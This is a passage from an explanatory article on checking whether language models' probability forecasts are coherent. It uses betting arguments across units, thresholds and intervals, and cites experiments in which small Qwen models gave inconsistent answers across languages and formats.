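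The correlation of 0.91 therefore gives little reason to trust any particular forecast. It compares whole models, so it might help someone choose between two models before the outcomes are known, but it doesn't show that a single model's coherent forecasts are more accurate than its incoherent ones. Even the most accurate model in the stock study did only slightly better than a forecaster who knew how often returns fall in each range. That forecaster's probabilities would be perfectly coherent, but the forecaster would still have no idea whether a stock would rise the next day.

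A user with a single forecast of 40% can check its coherence only by asking a related question. If the model gives the opposite event a 75% chance, the two forecasts add up to 115%, so at least one is off by 7.5 points or more. If it gives 60%, the user learns only that the model can subtract from 100 or that its forecasts are consistent across the two conversations.

### Thresholds in different units

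The betting test also works across units, because a threshold describes the same event in any unit. A temperature of 30 °C is exactly 86 °F. If a model gives a 40% chance that tomorrow will be hotter than 30 °C and a 52% chance that it will be hotter than 86 °F, a bettor can buy half a ticket on the first forecast and sell half a ticket on the second. Both tickets always win or lose together, so the bettor keeps 0.06, half the gap between the forecasts.

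Dragonevskiy measured this kind of profit by asking small models about each statement twice, as a yes-or-no question in Russian and as a true-or-false question in English. The average profit was 0.15 for Qwen2.5-1.5B and 0.06 for Qwen2.5-7B. For 13% of statements, the larger model's two probabilities differed by more than 50 points. It contradicted itself mostly on comparisons of mountain heights and river lengths, and was almost perfectly consistent about capital cities. The experiment changed the language and the format together, so it doesn't show which caused the gaps.

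Dragonevskiy also suggests why such gaps might arise. If two groups of writers disagree about a claim and write in different styles, a model trained only to predict text will correctly use the style of a question as a clue to which group is writing. If the claim is supported by 60% of the texts in one style and 40% in the other, the model's answers will differ by 20 percentage points, and more training on the same texts will not close the gap. The same could happen with units if people who write in Fahrenheit and people who write in Celsius make different claims about the weather. The argument applies most directly to models that only predict text, because chatbots receive further training that could narrow the gap.

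The thresholds don't have to be equal. A higher temperature can't be likelier to be exceeded than a lower one, so the probabilities must never rise as the threshold does. Suppose a model gives these four forecasts:

| Question | Threshold in °C | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Hotter than 80 °F? | 26.7 | 70% |
| Hotter than 30 °C? | 30.0 | 40% |
| Hotter than 90 °F? | 32.2 | 46% |
| Hotter than 35 °C? | 35.0 | 10% |

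The Fahrenheit forecasts fall from 70% to 46% and the Celsius forecasts from 40% to 10%, so a test that used only one unit would find no inconsistency. But the two sets contradict each other, because they give a higher probability to exceeding 90 °F than to exceeding 30 °C, even though 90 °F is hotter. Buying half a ticket on "hotter than 30 °C" and selling half a ticket on "hotter than 90 °F" guarantees a profit of 0.03, plus another 0.50 if the temperature is between the two.

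The same test works on intervals. The 90% intervals of 500–700 km and 600–800 miles don't overlap, so a bettor who sells half a ticket on each collects 0.90, pays out at most 0.50, and is sure of at least 0.40. The test catches less when one interval lies inside the other. A model that gives 90% to both 800–1,300 km and 550–700 miles (885–1,127 km) is coherent only if it gives zero probability to distances of 800–885 km and 1,127–1,300 km. Few models would give zero if asked about those ranges. The tester may be able to expose a contradiction by also asking for the chance that the distance exceeds 1,127 km, since any answer above 10% contradicts the interval in miles.

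Rounding alone can produce a guaranteed profit of up to 0.005 when forecasts are given in whole percentages. That is more than GPT-OSS-120B's average in the stock study, so a tester should ask for more decimal places.

Andrews and Sarkar's stock questions would suit this test well, because their prompt gives the standard deviation of the stock's returns. If that deviation is 2%, "above 1 standard deviation" and "a gain of more than 2%" are the same event. A tester could ask all 14 questions in both forms and calculate the guaranteed profit for each form separately, then for all 28 forecasts together. Any profit above the larger of the two single-form profits must come from contradictions between the forms. Asking the 14 questions twice in the same form would show how much of that excess is ordinary variation between runs.
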